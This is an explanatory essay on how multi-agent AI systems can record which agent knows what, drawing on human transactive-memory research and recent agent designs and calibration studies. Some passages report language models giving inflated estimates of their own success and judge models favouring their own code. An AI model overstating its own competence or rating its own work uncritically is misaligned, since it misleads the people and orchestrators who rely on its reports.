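# How multi-agent AI systems should track which agent knows what

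## How groups keep track of who knows what

A multi-agent system is a set of AI agents that exchange messages or work products while they do a task. Each agent is an AI model (today usually a large language model) with instructions, tools such as a search function or a calculator, and often a memory, so that it can carry out a task in several steps. Many of these systems have an orchestrator, an agent or ordinary program that divides the task, assigns the parts and assembles the results. The orchestrator needs some record of what each agent can do to assign the parts sensibly, and an agent needs one to decide whether to build on another's work. Psychologists have studied the human version of this problem since the 1980s, in couples, student groups and company teams. They call the solution a transactive memory system, which consists of the division of knowledge among a group's members and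 their shared understanding of who knows what.

A company with several hundred supplier contracts might have employees put their questions to an orchestrator, which directs a search agent that looks through the contract archive, a calculation agent, and a drafting agent that writes the reply. If an employee asks what it would cost to end the packaging contract early, the orchestrator has the search agent find the termination clause and the calculation agent work out the fee from it, then gives the clause and the fee to the drafting agent. Saying that an agent "knows" something here means only that it can produce the right answer, whether from its training, a document it has open, or a tool.

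### The directory

The psychologist Daniel Wegner introduced the concept of transactive memory in 1985, with Giuliano and Hertel, to explain how couples remember things. One partner may not know where the candles are but can still find them in a blackout by asking the other. *Transactive Memory in Close Relationships* (Wegner, Erber and Raymond, 1991) compares this with how computers share memory. Some computers read from and write to one common store. People can't do that because their brains aren't connected, so they are more like separate machines that each keep a directory, a short and current record of what the others hold. If two people each know roughly what the other knows in detail, both can draw on both memories.

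A group uses the directory whenever information comes in or goes out. When something new arrives, the members decide whose field it belongs to and pass it to that member (encoding). That member keeps the details, and the others remember only who has them (storage). When somebody needs the details, they look up the likely holder and ask (retrieval). Wegner (1995), in *A Computer Network Model of Human Transactive Memory*, names three processes that keep this system working: directory updating (learning who knows what), information allocation (giving new items to the right member), and retrieval coordination (using the directory to plan a search). Suppose an amendment to the packaging contract reaches the contracts team by email. The search agent can find it next month if it is filed in the archive, but will miss it if it is filed among the drafting agent's model letters, even though the company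 has the document.

People base their first entries about a stranger's knowledge on stereotypes, which Wegner and colleagues call default settings. Better entries come from agreement (if you agree to do the bills, you become the one who knows about money), from signs of who is more expert, and from noticing who had access to the information first, longest or most recently. All of these sources have counterparts among agents. The label "calculation agent" works as a default, an instruction that assigns it all the sums is an agreed entry, and a log of which agent opened which contract is a record of access.

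An existing directory can also interfere with a new one. Wegner and colleagues took 59 couples who had been dating for at least three months, kept some together and paired the rest with a stranger from another couple. Without talking, each pair studied 64 sentences containing items from seven fields, such as food, history and television. The experimenters told some pairs which partner should remember which fields and gave the others no plan. Without a plan, the real couples recalled 31.4 items on average and the strangers 27.6. With an imposed plan, the couples recalled only 23.8 and the strangers 30.1. (The article prints two slightly different sets of means for the strangers, but the pattern is the same in both.) The couples' advantage without a plan was modest, and Wegner and colleagues call it not particularly robust. The imposed plan reduced the couples' recall by about twice as much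 as that advantage. Wegner and colleagues attribute the drop to a conflict between the imposed plan and the unspoken division of labour the couples already had.

The couples also agreed on which partner knew more in an average of 5.5 of the seven fields, compared with 4.0 for strangers and 3.5 expected by chance. Their agreement does not show that the partner they named actually knew more, and the difference between agreeing and being right matters a good deal.

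### Signs of a working system, and whether the directory is right

Researchers can't see a directory that exists only in people's heads, so they look for its effects. Lewis (2003), in *Measuring transactive memory systems in the field*, built the questionnaire that most later studies use. It covers specialization (how much members' knowledge or skills differ), credibility (how much members believe that one another's knowledge is reliable), and coordination (how smoothly they combine their knowledge and work). Credibility makes sense for AI agents even if one doubts that they believe anything. If the calculation agent uses a clause from the search agent in its calculations without checking it, the search agent has credibility in that team.

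Lewis and Herndon (2011), in *Transactive Memory Systems*, argue that such a system consists of an organised store of knowledge, including the directory, and the processes by which members encode, store and retrieve that knowledge. Specialization, credibility and coordination are signs that these parts are working, not parts themselves. Any one sign is weak evidence, since a group may coordinate well because it follows a strict schedule or has a formal hierarchy. This is close to the normal case for agents. An orchestrator that always calls search, then calculation, then drafting will coordinate well even if it has no information about what any agent is good at.

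Lewis and Herndon also object to the popular shorthand that a transactive memory system is "a shared understanding of who knows what". It omits that members must know different things and that the group must use the directory. In *An analysis of the Transactive Memory System construct and corresponding empirical research*, Wagner (2016) reports that in an experiment with hidden profiles (group tasks in which the facts everyone holds point to a wrong answer), knowing who held which facts did not by itself improve decisions.

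A group can show all the signs, though, and still have a directory that is wrong. Brandon and Hollingshead's *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations* (2004) distinguishes three properties of a group's system. Accuracy is the degree to which members' beliefs about one another's expertise are true. Sharedness is the degree to which members have the same picture of the system. Validation, despite its name, is the degree to which members take part in the system, for instance by sending questions to the person the directory points to. Brandon and Hollingshead call a group that is high on all three convergent, and they treat convergence as the best state for a group. They also describe each directory entry as a link between a task, the expertise it needs and a person. Such entries are more specific than "the search agent is good at contracts", and problems tend to show up at that level of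 detail.

Suppose the search agent's directory entry is "finds supplier contracts and their amendments". The agent does find contracts, but it can't read scanned pages, and the company keeps most of its amendments as scans. The packaging contract, signed in 2021, sets the early termination fee at 10% of the remaining value, and a scanned amendment from 2023 cut that to 5%. The calculation agent correctly works out 10% of the remaining $400,000 and gets $40,000, but the right fee is $20,000. The drafting agent then writes a clear and confident reply with the wrong fee.

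Credibility in this team is high because every agent uses the search agent's results without checking them. Sharedness is high because they all work from the same entry, and validation is high because each agent does the part that the directory assigns to it. But accuracy is low on the one point that matters. Nothing inside the team will reveal the error, because each agent's work looks right to the next agent. It will surface only if somebody opens the scan or the supplier mentions the smaller fee.

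### What the human evidence supports

Liang, Moreland and Argote (1995) extended the idea from couples to work groups with an experiment in *Group Versus Individual Training and Group-Performance*. They taught 90 students to assemble transistor radios, some in groups of three and some alone. A week later, in 30 same-gender groups of three, the students had to recall the procedure and build a radio. Those who had trained in groups stayed in them, while those who had trained alone were put into new groups. The groups that had trained together recalled more and built better radios. King (2017) notes in *Measuring Transactive Memory Systems Using Network Analysis* that they were not faster.

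Two raters also watched videotapes of the groups and scored them from one to seven on how much members specialised in different parts of the job, how smoothly they worked together and how much they trusted one another's knowledge of radios. Lewis later based a questionnaire on these behaviours. The groups that had trained together scored higher on all three. Liang and colleagues concluded that joint training helped mainly because it built a transactive memory system, and the result held after they accounted for group cohesion and social identity.

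People who train together also get used to working in a group, and that alone might help them build better radios. To test this, Moreland had some students train in groups and then build the radio with different people. King reports that these reshuffled groups did worse than the groups that stayed intact, so the benefit of training together came largely from knowing particular partners rather than from a general skill in teamwork. This benefit may not extend to all groups. In a later study of 97 groups that Wagner reviews, joint training improved recall and reduced errors in single-sex groups but gave inconsistent results in mixed groups.

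For people who build agent teams, the most useful follow-up is probably Moreland and Myaskovsky's 2000 study of 189 students in 63 groups. Some students trained alone and then received information about their partners' skills. Their groups scored higher on transactive memory than groups without that information, and King reports no significant difference between them and the groups that had trained together. But with 63 groups spread over three conditions, the study could easily have missed a real difference. *Communication in Transactive Memory Systems*, a 2021 review of 64 studies by Yan, Hollingshead and colleagues, found that these systems form through communication about expertise. Moreland and Myaskovsky's result suggests that a third party can provide that communication, in effect as a written directory. However, the information the students received was based on feedback about how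 people had performed, which is a better basis than most descriptions of an AI agent have.

Lewis then took the idea out of the laboratory. Her questionnaire has 15 statements, five each for specialization, credibility and coordination, and members rate them on a five-point scale. She tried it on three samples, for which Wagner gives the head counts:

| Sample | Teams | People |
|---|---|---|
| Students assembling telephones in a laboratory | 124 | 372 |
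| MBA students on consulting projects | 64 | 260 |
| Teams in technology companies | 27 | 146 |

The answers were consistent with one another, correlated with other measures of transactive memory and with the causes and effects that the theory predicts, and were unrelated to things the theory treats as separate. This is good evidence that specialization, credibility and coordination tend to occur together in real teams, but it is not evidence that the teams' directories were right, because the members supplied all the ratings, and members who share a false belief will rate one another highly. Averaging the ratings also loses information. King points out that a team whose members score 3, 3, 3 and 3 on credibility has the same average as a team with 5, 5, 1 and 1, although an orchestrator would want to treat those teams very differently. Researchers still disagree about what the scale measures.

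Austin's *Transactive memory in organizational groups* (2003) directly tests whether accuracy matters, using 27 established groups with 263 members in total. Each group was responsible for a line of merchandise and went on working together after the research ended. Austin combined four measures: how much the group knew in total, how specialised its members were, how far they agreed on who knew what, and how accurate they were about it. Groups with higher combined scores came closer to their goals and got better evaluations from their own members and from outsiders. This held for both knowledge about the task and knowledge about who had useful contacts outside the group. According to Wagner, accuracy predicted performance best of the four measures.

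On its own, that result is a strong case for putting accuracy first, but it rests on correlations in 27 groups, and a group that does well may simply find it easier to see who deserves the credit. Wagner reports that Cruz, Perez and Ramos followed 44 student groups through a business game in 2007 and found that accuracy made no difference to results, while groups with more agreement about who knew what did worse. Groups that left it to a leader to coordinate their expertise did better. One plausible reading is that a group can manage without a shared directory if one capable member holds it and the others follow. An orchestrator works in roughly this way, so the drafting agent may not need to know the search agent's weak points as long as the orchestrator does. But the system would then depend heavily on the orchestrator's copy of the directory, and this reading hardly explains why accuracy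 should make no difference. Austin's groups were long-established and had real responsibilities, so they seem a somewhat better guide to a system that a company will use every day.

The kind of task matters as well. Lewis and Herndon expect a transactive memory system to help most when the work divides into parts that need different skills, when members share a goal, and when people can show that an answer is right. They offer these as propositions for others to test. The question about the packaging contract meets all three conditions, but a request for five company slogan ideas would not.

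### Where AI agents differ from colleagues

All of these studies involve people, who join a group with different histories, remember last week and remain the same person from one day to the next. Any of this may be untrue of agents.

If the three contract agents run on the same model, they share nearly everything it learned in training and differ only in their instructions, tools and context (the text each has in front of it during a run). The calculation agent is better at arithmetic only because it has a calculator, and the drafting agent would gain the same ability if the builder gave it the calculator. Much of the team's directory therefore records access, such as which agent can open the archive, which has read the 2021 contract in full and which has seen only a summary. Shared training also makes the agents poor checks on one another. If the model tends to misread a certain kind of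 termination clause, the drafting agent will probably misread it in the same way as the search agent. A team built from different models has more real specialization, so its directory has more to record.

Agents also differ from people in what they remember. The radio builders learned about their partners in a single training session and still benefited a week later. Many agents keep nothing between runs, so after a thousand contract questions the search agent starts the next one exactly as it started the first. Under Wegner's original definition, all of the group's knowledge is held in its members' memories. For agents like these, any knowledge that lasts between runs has to be stored outside them, in a file or database that somebody maintains and that the orchestrator reads at the start of each run.

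People can read and correct a written directory, and the builder can easily share it by giving every agent the same text. But agreement among the agents is then no longer good evidence that the directory is right. Three agents who agree that the search agent handles amendments may only have read the same line, whereas three colleagues who agree that Maria is the one to ask about tax may each have asked her and found the answer good.

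Lewis and Herndon describe an experiment in which work groups had one member replaced. The groups tended to keep their old division of labour, which no longer fitted, and their performance suffered. When the experimenters coached them to stop and think about what the group now knew, the problem went away, and these groups did better than groups whose membership had never changed. The people in these groups could see that someone new had joined, but a company can replace the model behind the search agent without changing the agent's name, tools or directory entry. The past results in that entry then describe the old model. If all three agents run on that model, a single update puts all three entries in doubt.

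## What to record about each agent, and where to keep it

The directory entry that misled the contracts team, "finds supplier contracts and their amendments", combines several facts. The search agent could open the scanned 2023 amendment because it was in the archive, but it couldn't read the page. A better entry would list separately what information an agent can reach, what it can do, how reliably it does it, and what the company permits it to do.

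An orchestrator that mistakes reach for ability will treat the search agent's results as covering every document in the archive, including scans. Ability also differs from reliability. The calculation agent can work out a termination fee, but in one case out of twenty it might start from the contract's total value instead of its remaining value. Whether that error rate is acceptable depends on the sum at stake. Permission is separate too. The search agent's login may well open the folder of employment contracts even though nobody has authorised the agent to read it. Or the company may have authorised it to read a subsidiary's contracts, but nobody has connected that archive yet.

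Each shortfall also needs a different remedy. A builder can connect the archive if an agent can't reach a document, add a text-recognition tool if it can't read scans, and arrange for someone to check its work if it reads them badly. If the agent lacks permission, whoever is responsible for the contracts has to decide whether to grant it. When an entry merges the four, the builder can't tell which remedy is needed.

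### Tying an entry to a task and an agent

In *Transactive Memory Systems in Organizations*, Brandon and Hollingshead call their three-part directory entry a task-expertise-person unit. They treat it as a basic building block of transactive memory and model how group members construct, evaluate and use these units. In *The Catalyst Effect*, Mell, van Knippenberg and van Ginkel (2013) use a shorter form that links only a person and a field, as in "Paul knows about marketing". The short form is easier to count, which suited their experiment, but it leaves out the task, and recording the task would have exposed the problem in the contracts team.

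Suppose the builder writes the task as "find the early termination fee now in force in a supplier contract". The expertise required is finding the contract and every later amendment, reading them all, and working out which terms still apply. Writing this down, instead of just "good at contracts", prompts the builder to check whether the agent can read all the amendments.

How finely to divide the tasks is a matter of judgement. Very broad tasks hide weaknesses like the one with scans, and very narrow ones leave each entry with only two or three past results. A sensible rule is to split a task when the agent's reach, ability or results clearly differ within it.

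When the "person" in the unit is an agent, the entry should record the model version, instructions, tools and memory, because a label like "the search agent" can stay the same when the model behind it changes. A small change to the instructions can matter as much as a change of model. For example, if the builder tells the search agent to summarise clauses instead of quoting them, "10% of the remaining value" may reach the calculation agent as "a 10% fee".

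An agent that adds to its notes after every run changes slightly each time, so if each state of its memory had its own entry, no entry would ever have more than one result. It is more practical to identify the agent by its model version, instructions and tools, and to note whether it keeps a memory and when somebody last cleared or edited it.

### What existing designs store

Builders have already tried several kinds of record, with different contents and different writers. The simplest is a self-description. In the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol, a standard for messages between agents that different companies have built, the builder writes an agent card for each agent. The card is a short structured file at a fixed address on the agent's own web server, and other agents read it to find out what the agent offers and how to reach it. specification.website's *A2A agent cards* lists the required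 fields as a name, a description, a version number, the addresses and formats the agent uses, its capabilities and its skills. Each skill has an identifier, a name, some tags and a description, which can be as short as "Say hi," the description of the agent's only skill in a worked example from the Agentic AI Foundation.

Some of the card's field names could mislead a newcomer. In Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, "capabilities" covers technical options, such as whether the agent can send its response piece by piece. The security fields describe how callers identify themselves, not what the agent may do. The list has no field for a success rate or a test result. A card can carry a digital signature, which helps a reader confirm who issued it, but a signed description can still be wrong.

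The card may also not show which model is behind an agent. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification*, which reached version 1.0 in March 2026, lets agents work together based on declared capabilities, without having to reveal their plans or how their tools work. This suits companies that don't want to share their methods, but it makes the card a poor guide to identity. The site specification.website advises builders to raise a card's version number when its skill identifiers, addresses or capabilities change. A builder can switch models without changing any of these, so the version number may stay the same. A2A is a format for descriptions and includes no experiment on whether agents that read the cards choose better partners.

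*United Minds or Isolated Agents?* (Shang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes CoThinker, a system built to keep agents from being overloaded by one another's messages. Six agents, each with its own "thinking style", work on the same question for three rounds. After each round, a separate manager model rewrites a summary that every agent reads before the next round. The summary contains an expertise directory, the points of agreement, and the open disagreements. A typical directory entry is that the analytical agent flagged three inconsistencies in the data. The directory records what each agent has just contributed, and it is kept only while the agents work on that question.

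Shang and colleagues tested the system with and without the whole summary, so their results don't isolate the directory's effect. On mathematics problems, the summary raised Qwen3-30B's score from 76.4 to 81.9 but lowered the scores of two OpenAI models, GPT-5 Nano (62.4 to 56.0) and GPT-OSS-20B (58.4 to 57.2). Shang and colleagues found that the OpenAI models often refused to show intermediate reasoning, which left the manager little to summarise. With Gemini 1.5 Pro, the summary raised a logic puzzle score from 39.5 to 48.2 and changed the scores on five other tasks by less than two points. These models are older or smaller, but any directory that one model compiles by reading other agents' work should also depend on how much of that work they show.

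LLMA-Mem, described in *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), is the closest of these designs to a real track record. Its software keeps a profile of each agent and updates it after every task. The profile contains an identifier, areas of specialization, estimated proficiency for each type of task, a history of work with other agents, and an overall success rate. The software also stores team patterns, which link combinations of agents to the types of task they suit. These can capture problems that individual profiles miss, such as two capable agents that keep misreading each other's dates. The system uses both the profiles and the team patterns to divide tasks, assign roles and form teams.

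Wu and colleagues tested four models on 100 tasks each in coding, research and database work. Their main measure combines the quality of the result with the quality of communication, averaged over the whole sequence of tasks. LLMA-Mem beat the same system without memory in 11 of the 12 pairings of model and field, by 0.3 to 5.9 points, though eight of those gains were below 1.5. Qwen3-next-80B did slightly worse with LLMA-Mem on research. LLMA-Mem stores past episodes and reusable procedures as well as profiles, and Wu and colleagues tested them all together. It's quite possible that most of the improvement came from the procedures and very little from the profiles.

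In *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory* (Kim, He and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, agents look up what others have done without asking them. Agents that succeed at a task add their steps to a shared store as five-step excerpts. An agent in the middle of a new task can search for excerpts that began in a similar situation and see what the earlier agent did next. Despite the name, this is closer to the common store that Wegner contrasted with human memory than to a directory. Only the ranking program that decides which excerpt to show uses information about the agents that produced them, such as their benchmark scores.

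The experiments covered 34 models that used the store. In ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, the average success rate rose from 47% to 55% with a simple search, and to 64% with the best ranking program. Kim and colleagues trained that program on cases where they could compare how an agent did with and without an excerpt. On WebArena, which tests agents on websites, success rose only from 18% to 20%, or about two more tasks out of 88.

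Kim and colleagues found that agents gained from the work of weaker models as well as stronger ones, and that the difference in general ability hardly predicted the gain. A directory that gave each agent a single grade would therefore be a poor guide to whose work is worth reusing. The store in their study keeps only successes, which is reasonable for examples to imitate but doesn't show how reliable an agent is, because ten stored successes may come from ten attempts or from a hundred. Kim and colleagues also leave open what happens if a producer contributes malicious work.

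*Hivemind* (Sundaresan, 2026) extends the idea to a whole organisation, describing a protocol that lets one employee's AI assistant query the memory of a colleague's assistant. If Alice is stuck on a login problem that Bob solved three months ago, her assistant can retrieve his reasoning without interrupting him. The memories stay on their owners' machines. A central server holds only the list of who trusts whom and for which subjects, the encryption keys, a list of synonyms, and a list of cancelled permissions.

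Each assistant keeps a small directory of the colleagues it may query. A language model writes four or five plain descriptions of each subject a colleague shares, and the assistants exchange these daily. The model also writes a more detailed list of topics, but only when two people first connect. A separate digital token records who may query whose memory and on which subjects, and the owner can cancel it at any time. If an assistant has nothing relevant to a query, it can refer the asking assistant to another one.

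Sundaresan ran nine tests with three invented users on one machine, and all nine passed. In one, a query about a "compound registry" returned the right record, which was under Bob's label "drug-discovery". The tests had no real users and no comparison with another system, so they show that the protocol can run but not whether it is useful. Sundaresan also points out that naming the source of an answer doesn't make it correct.

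Set against the four parts of an entry, every one of these designs has gaps:

| Design | Reach | Ability | Reliability | Permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2A agent card | Only if the builder mentions it | Skills, in the builder's words | None | Only how callers identify themselves |
| CoThinker | None | Contributions in the last round | None | None |
| LLMA-Mem | None | Areas of specialization | Success rate and proficiency by task type | None |
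| Multi-Agent Transactive Memory | None | Excerpts of successful work | Producers' benchmark scores | None |
| Hivemind | Subjects in each memory | None | None | Subjects each colleague may query |

The gaps exist partly because the systems were built for different purposes. CoThinker's agents all see the same question, so it doesn't need to record reach. But a company can't adopt any of these records unchanged and expect it to prevent the packaging contract error. Even LLMA-Mem's proficiency estimates would help only if "contracts with scanned amendments" were one of its task types.

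### One directory or a copy in each agent

The orchestrator can hold the only directory, or every agent can have one. The closest human evidence comes from Mell and colleagues, who had 112 teams of three students act as consultants and rank five product ideas for each of two clients. Every team received the same five facts about who knew what. In some teams one member got all five, and in the others the facts were spread across all three.

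Mell and colleagues also varied how they divided the information about the products. In half the teams, each member knew everything about one or two products. In the other half, each member knew one or two kinds of fact about all of them, as specialists from different departments would. For a flavoured water, for example, the research department knew that 10 million bottles took 25,000 litres of syrup, and production knew that the company could get only 100,000 litres. The team had to combine these facts to see that the company could make at most 40 million bottles, while the finance department expected to sell 50 million.

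When the information was split between departments in this way, teams with one well-informed member ranked the products better. The advantage was small and reached the usual significance threshold only on a one-tailed test, which counts a difference only in the predicted direction. In recordings of the discussions, members of these teams asked one another more questions aimed at a particular person's knowledge and then combined more of the facts, which may explain their better rankings. When each member already had all the information about a product, it made no significant difference who held the directory.

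The result gives some support for using an informed orchestrator in a team like the contracts agents, where different agents hold the clause, the amendment and the sum. But Mell and colleagues compared one complete directory only with a divided one. They did not test giving every member a complete copy, which is hard to arrange among people but easy among agents. All five facts were true, so the experiment can't show what happens when the central member is wrong. The students also heard each other's questions and could pick up the habit of asking, whereas an orchestrator often talks to each agent separately.

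How the information was divided affected scores more than who held the directory. Teams whose members each knew whole products averaged 12.9 out of 24, while teams of specialists averaged 9.8. This may be the more useful finding for builders, because if one agent can read a contract together with all its amendments, there is less to coordinate and less room for errors in the directory.

The benefit of transactive memory, or knowing who knows what, also depends on the size of the group and how fast its tasks and knowledge change. *The Contingent Effects of Transactive Memory*, by Ren, Carley and Argote, examines this with ORGMEM, a computer simulation whose output they first compared with the results of laboratory experiments. In the simulation, transactive memory shortened response times by making knowledge easier to retrieve, and it improved decisions by helping the group coordinate and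 evaluate its work. Small groups gained more in decision quality, while large groups, and groups whose tasks or knowledge kept changing, gained more in time. On that basis, a directory should help a three-agent contracts team more with the quality of its answers, and a company with hundreds of agents more with search time. However, the simulation modeled people, and it compared more transactive memory with less, so it doesn't settle where to keep the directory.

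Wu and colleagues tested AI agents with private memories, one shared memory, or both. Private memory scored 49.4 and shared memory 48.6, while the combination scored 46.9, below the 48.0 that the same model scored without any memory. They think shared memories led agents to pick up procedures meant for a different role. The test used one model on coding tasks, and it changed where procedures and past episodes were kept along with the profiles, so it can't isolate the effect of sharing profiles. A debugging agent may well do better without the planning agent's procedures, but that is no reason to hide from it which agent can read scans.

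Because the evidence is so thin, practical considerations matter more. If every agent keeps an entry on every other agent, a team of three has six entries to maintain instead of three, and a team of 50 has 2,450 instead of 50. Storage costs almost nothing, but every entry an agent reads takes up room in its context and adds to the cost of each run. Copies also become inconsistent. If the builder gives the search agent a text-recognition tool and updates only the orchestrator's copy, the drafting agent may keep adding outdated warnings about scans.

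The usual objection to a central directory is that the whole team depends on it. If the file is unavailable, the orchestrator can't assign work sensibly, and if an entry is wrong or has been tampered with, it misleads every agent. Keeping copies solves the availability problem but does little about false entries, because the copies repeat them. Agents can check an entry independently only if each keeps its own record of its dealings with the others, but each record is then based on less evidence. If ten agents each use a tenth of the search agent's work, each will take about ten times as long to notice the search agent's trouble with scans as they would with a shared record.

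For a small team inside one company, a single central file therefore seems the better default. The builder should keep earlier versions and limit who can change the file, and the orchestrator can pass each agent the few lines it needs for its part of the job. Agents should be able to report results that contradict the file, but not rewrite it. An organisation whose departments may not read one another's documents has more reason to follow Hivemind. In Hivemind, the details stay with their owners, each assistant finds the right colleague through its own directory or a referral, and the central server only passes on encrypted messages and keeps track of who trusts whom. However, a colleague's knowledge is unavailable whenever their machine is offline.

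### A complete entry

For the contracts team, an entry in the central file might look like this, with invented figures:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Task | Find the early termination fee now in force in a supplier contract |
| Expertise needed | Find the contract and every later amendment, read them all, and work out which terms still apply |
| Agent | Search agent, configuration 7: model version of 12 October 2026, instructions version 4, archive search and text reader, no memory between runs |
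| Reach | All signed supplier contracts and amendments since 2015, including scans; no email and no drafts |
| Ability | Finds and quotes clauses in typed documents; recognises that a file is a scan but can't read it |
| Reliability | Typed documents only: 45 of 46 fees right. With a scanned amendment: 5 of 14 right |
| Source of these results | Contracts staff compared all 60 answers with the signed documents, 2 to 13 November 2026 |
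| Permission | May read supplier contracts; may not open employment contracts, change files or write to suppliers; approved by the head of procurement |
| Otherwise | Send scanned amendments to the contracts desk |

The five correct answers in the second group came from contracts whose scanned amendment had left the fee unchanged. The agent was right by luck, so the entry needs a line for its ability as well as one for its results. The entry deliberately omits the overall rate of 50 out of 60, or 83%, because it understates the agent's accuracy on typed contracts and greatly overstates it on the others.

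Different people and programs should fill in different lines of the search agent's record, and the agent itself should write none of it. The builder knows the configuration and the tools, the archive's access settings show what the agent can reach, the head of procurement decides what it may do, and staff who looked at the signed documents supply the results.

With this entry, the orchestrator can see that the packaging contract has a scanned amendment and send the scan to the contracts desk before anyone calculates a fee. The calculation agent needs only one line, not the whole table, with the clause it receives: "A scanned amendment exists, and the search agent has not read it."

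## How to measure each agent's competence and keep the record current

Staff established the search agent's record of 45 correct fees out of 46 on typed contracts by comparing its answers with the signed documents. That takes time, so a builder will be tempted to use evidence that takes less work to collect, such as the agent's own estimate of how likely it is to succeed, other agents' ratings of its work, or its score on test questions with known answers before it starts.

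### What agents predict about themselves

Asking an agent to estimate its own chances of success takes little effort and works even for a task that nobody has tried before, but the estimates are usually much too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling. They dropped 13 that were already solved or badly posed. For the remaining 87, the model's estimates added up to about 54 expected solutions, but it found nine. The study probably exaggerates the gap somewhat, because selecting problems the model felt optimistic about favors those it was too optimistic about.

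Ordinary programming work shows the same pattern. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 programming tasks to agents built on three models. A second agent built on the same model then inspected each finished solution and estimated the chance that it was correct.

| Model | When it gave the estimate | Average estimate | Actual success | AUROC |
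|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra | Before attempting a conjecture | 62% | 10% | 0.71 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | After seeing the finished code | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | After seeing the finished code | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After seeing the finished code | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

The last column, AUROC, measures whether an agent gives higher estimates to the tasks it goes on to solve. An agent that does this is useful even if all its estimates are too high. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. Sol Ultra settled four of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, and only five of the other 70. These figures are rough because there were only nine successes, but someone with a limited budget would have done well to try the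 conjectures with the highest estimates first.

The coding agents were much worse at ranking their work. They ranked it slightly better before any code existed (0.53 to 0.64), perhaps because a plausible-looking solution raised their confidence, though the difference was not statistically significant for any single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) found that every model they tried was overconfident on 1,140 short coding tasks, but most were better than chance at ranking them. Newer and larger models were generally no better at ranking, although Claude models did improve.

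Part of the ranking may reflect only task difficulty. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) reports two sets of runs on ALFWorld's household tasks, using small models not specially trained in forecasting. In the first few steps, the models' confidence separated tasks they would complete from those they wouldn't with an AUROC of about 0.83. When separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, the AUROC was 0.61 in one set and 0.46 in the other. A record of success by task type can supply much of the information about difficulty without asking the agent.

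Some models learn from their results. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine coding jobs in a row, chosen so that each model could do about half. Each success earned $1 and each failure lost $1, and the models saw how the jobs they accepted turned out. At the end, all of them still predicted success more than half the time. But Claude Sonnet 3.5 was turning down about half the jobs by the fifth one and made money, while GPT-4.1 hardly changed and roughly broke even. These models are old, and newer ones may well do better. Still, an orchestrator that calculates success rates from a record doesn't have to rely on each agent learning from its own results.

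A builder can also correct stated confidence afterwards, which *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends doing before treating such numbers as probabilities. For GPT-5.2 Codex, Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that converts stated confidence into observed success, and the average gap between the two fell from 0.42 to 0.01. But an agent that succeeded on about 35% of its tasks and answered "35%" for every one would also have a gap close to zero, and its answers would be no help in choosing between tasks. Fitting the curve also requires known outcomes, which the builder was hoping to do without.

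### Why ratings by other agents aren't enough

Kaddour and colleagues found that models were also overconfident when they reviewed code from other model families, so using a judge from a different company doesn't necessarily solve the problem. GPT-5.2 Codex favoured its own code by 23 percentage points, but Gemini 3 Pro favoured GPT's code over its own by 19, so favouritism can't be the whole explanation. When the three models predicted before any work began whether a task would succeed, they agreed in 87% of cases, but only 13% of those agreements were right.

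*Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (2026) asked a supervising agent to review data analyses and estimate how often rerunning them with slightly different but reasonable choices would lead to a more positive conclusion. The agent's estimates had a correlation of 0.34 with the rerun results when the data contained a real effect, but only 0.18 when they contained none, which is when a warning would have been most valuable.

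Ratings carry some information, enough to decide which answers staff should look at first. In *Blind Spots* (2026), a comparison of small and large models on computer tasks, each model read the logs of 32 attempts by the small model Qwen3.5-9B at a task and picked the attempt it thought most likely to have succeeded. A random choice would have been right 42% of the time and a perfect judge 85%. The large model, GLM-5.2, was right 65% of the time, and the small models 54% and 55%.

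But a rating measures only whether an answer looks right given what the rating agent has seen. The $40,000 fee for the packaging contract looks right to any agent that hasn't seen the scanned amendment, so ten such agents would all rate it highly. If the orchestrator stored those ratings as successes, the search agent's recorded reliability would rise with every wrong fee, and the orchestrator would send it more amended contracts. Outcome feedback has to come from a source that can reveal the mistake, such as the signed amendment or, for code, running the program to see whether it crashes.

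### Tests and track records

A test provides such feedback before the agent does any real work, and a mistake on it does no harm. For the contracts team, the test might have 60 questions about old contracts whose fees staff have already worked out, including a fair number of contracts with scanned amendments. Every candidate agent can take the same test, so comparisons are usually fairer than those based on real work.

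The builder should test the whole agent rather than copy the model's published score. *Blind Spots* ran the same models with four harnesses (a harness is the software that gives a model its tools and carries out its commands). Qwen3.5-9B averaged 43.1% with one harness and 25.0% with another. GLM-5.2 did best, at 84.2%, with the harness that was worst for the small model Tmax-9B. So a builder can't assume that a harness will affect one model the way it affects another.

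Asking each question more than once also helps, because it shows both what an agent can do and how often it does it. Tmax-9B completed 55% of one set of tasks on a single attempt, but 84% at least once in 32 attempts. An orchestrator that gets a single answer and can't recognise a good one should use the 55% figure.

But a test is useful only to the extent that it resembles the work, and the work changes. The track record comes from the company's own tasks, so it should gradually replace the test. The record can also mislead, however. If the drafting agent quotes a supplier $40,000 and the supplier says nothing, that doesn't show the figure was right, because a supplier has little reason to object to being offered too much. An agent will seem worse than it is if staff check only answers that look odd, and the search agent will seem better than it is if the orchestrator sends it only easy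 contracts. The simplest remedy is for staff to check a random sample of answers in each type of task and count only those.

### From results to an estimate

Suppose an agent has answered 8 of 10 contract questions correctly and 2 of 5 sums. The raw success rates are 80% and 40%, but raw rates behave badly with little evidence. An agent with one success in one trial would have a perfect score. A common fix is to estimate the chance of success as

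(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

which amounts to starting every agent with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure. A new agent gets 1/2, and one success in one trial gives 2/3. For the contract questions the estimate is 9/12, or 0.75, and for the sums it is 3/7, or 0.43.

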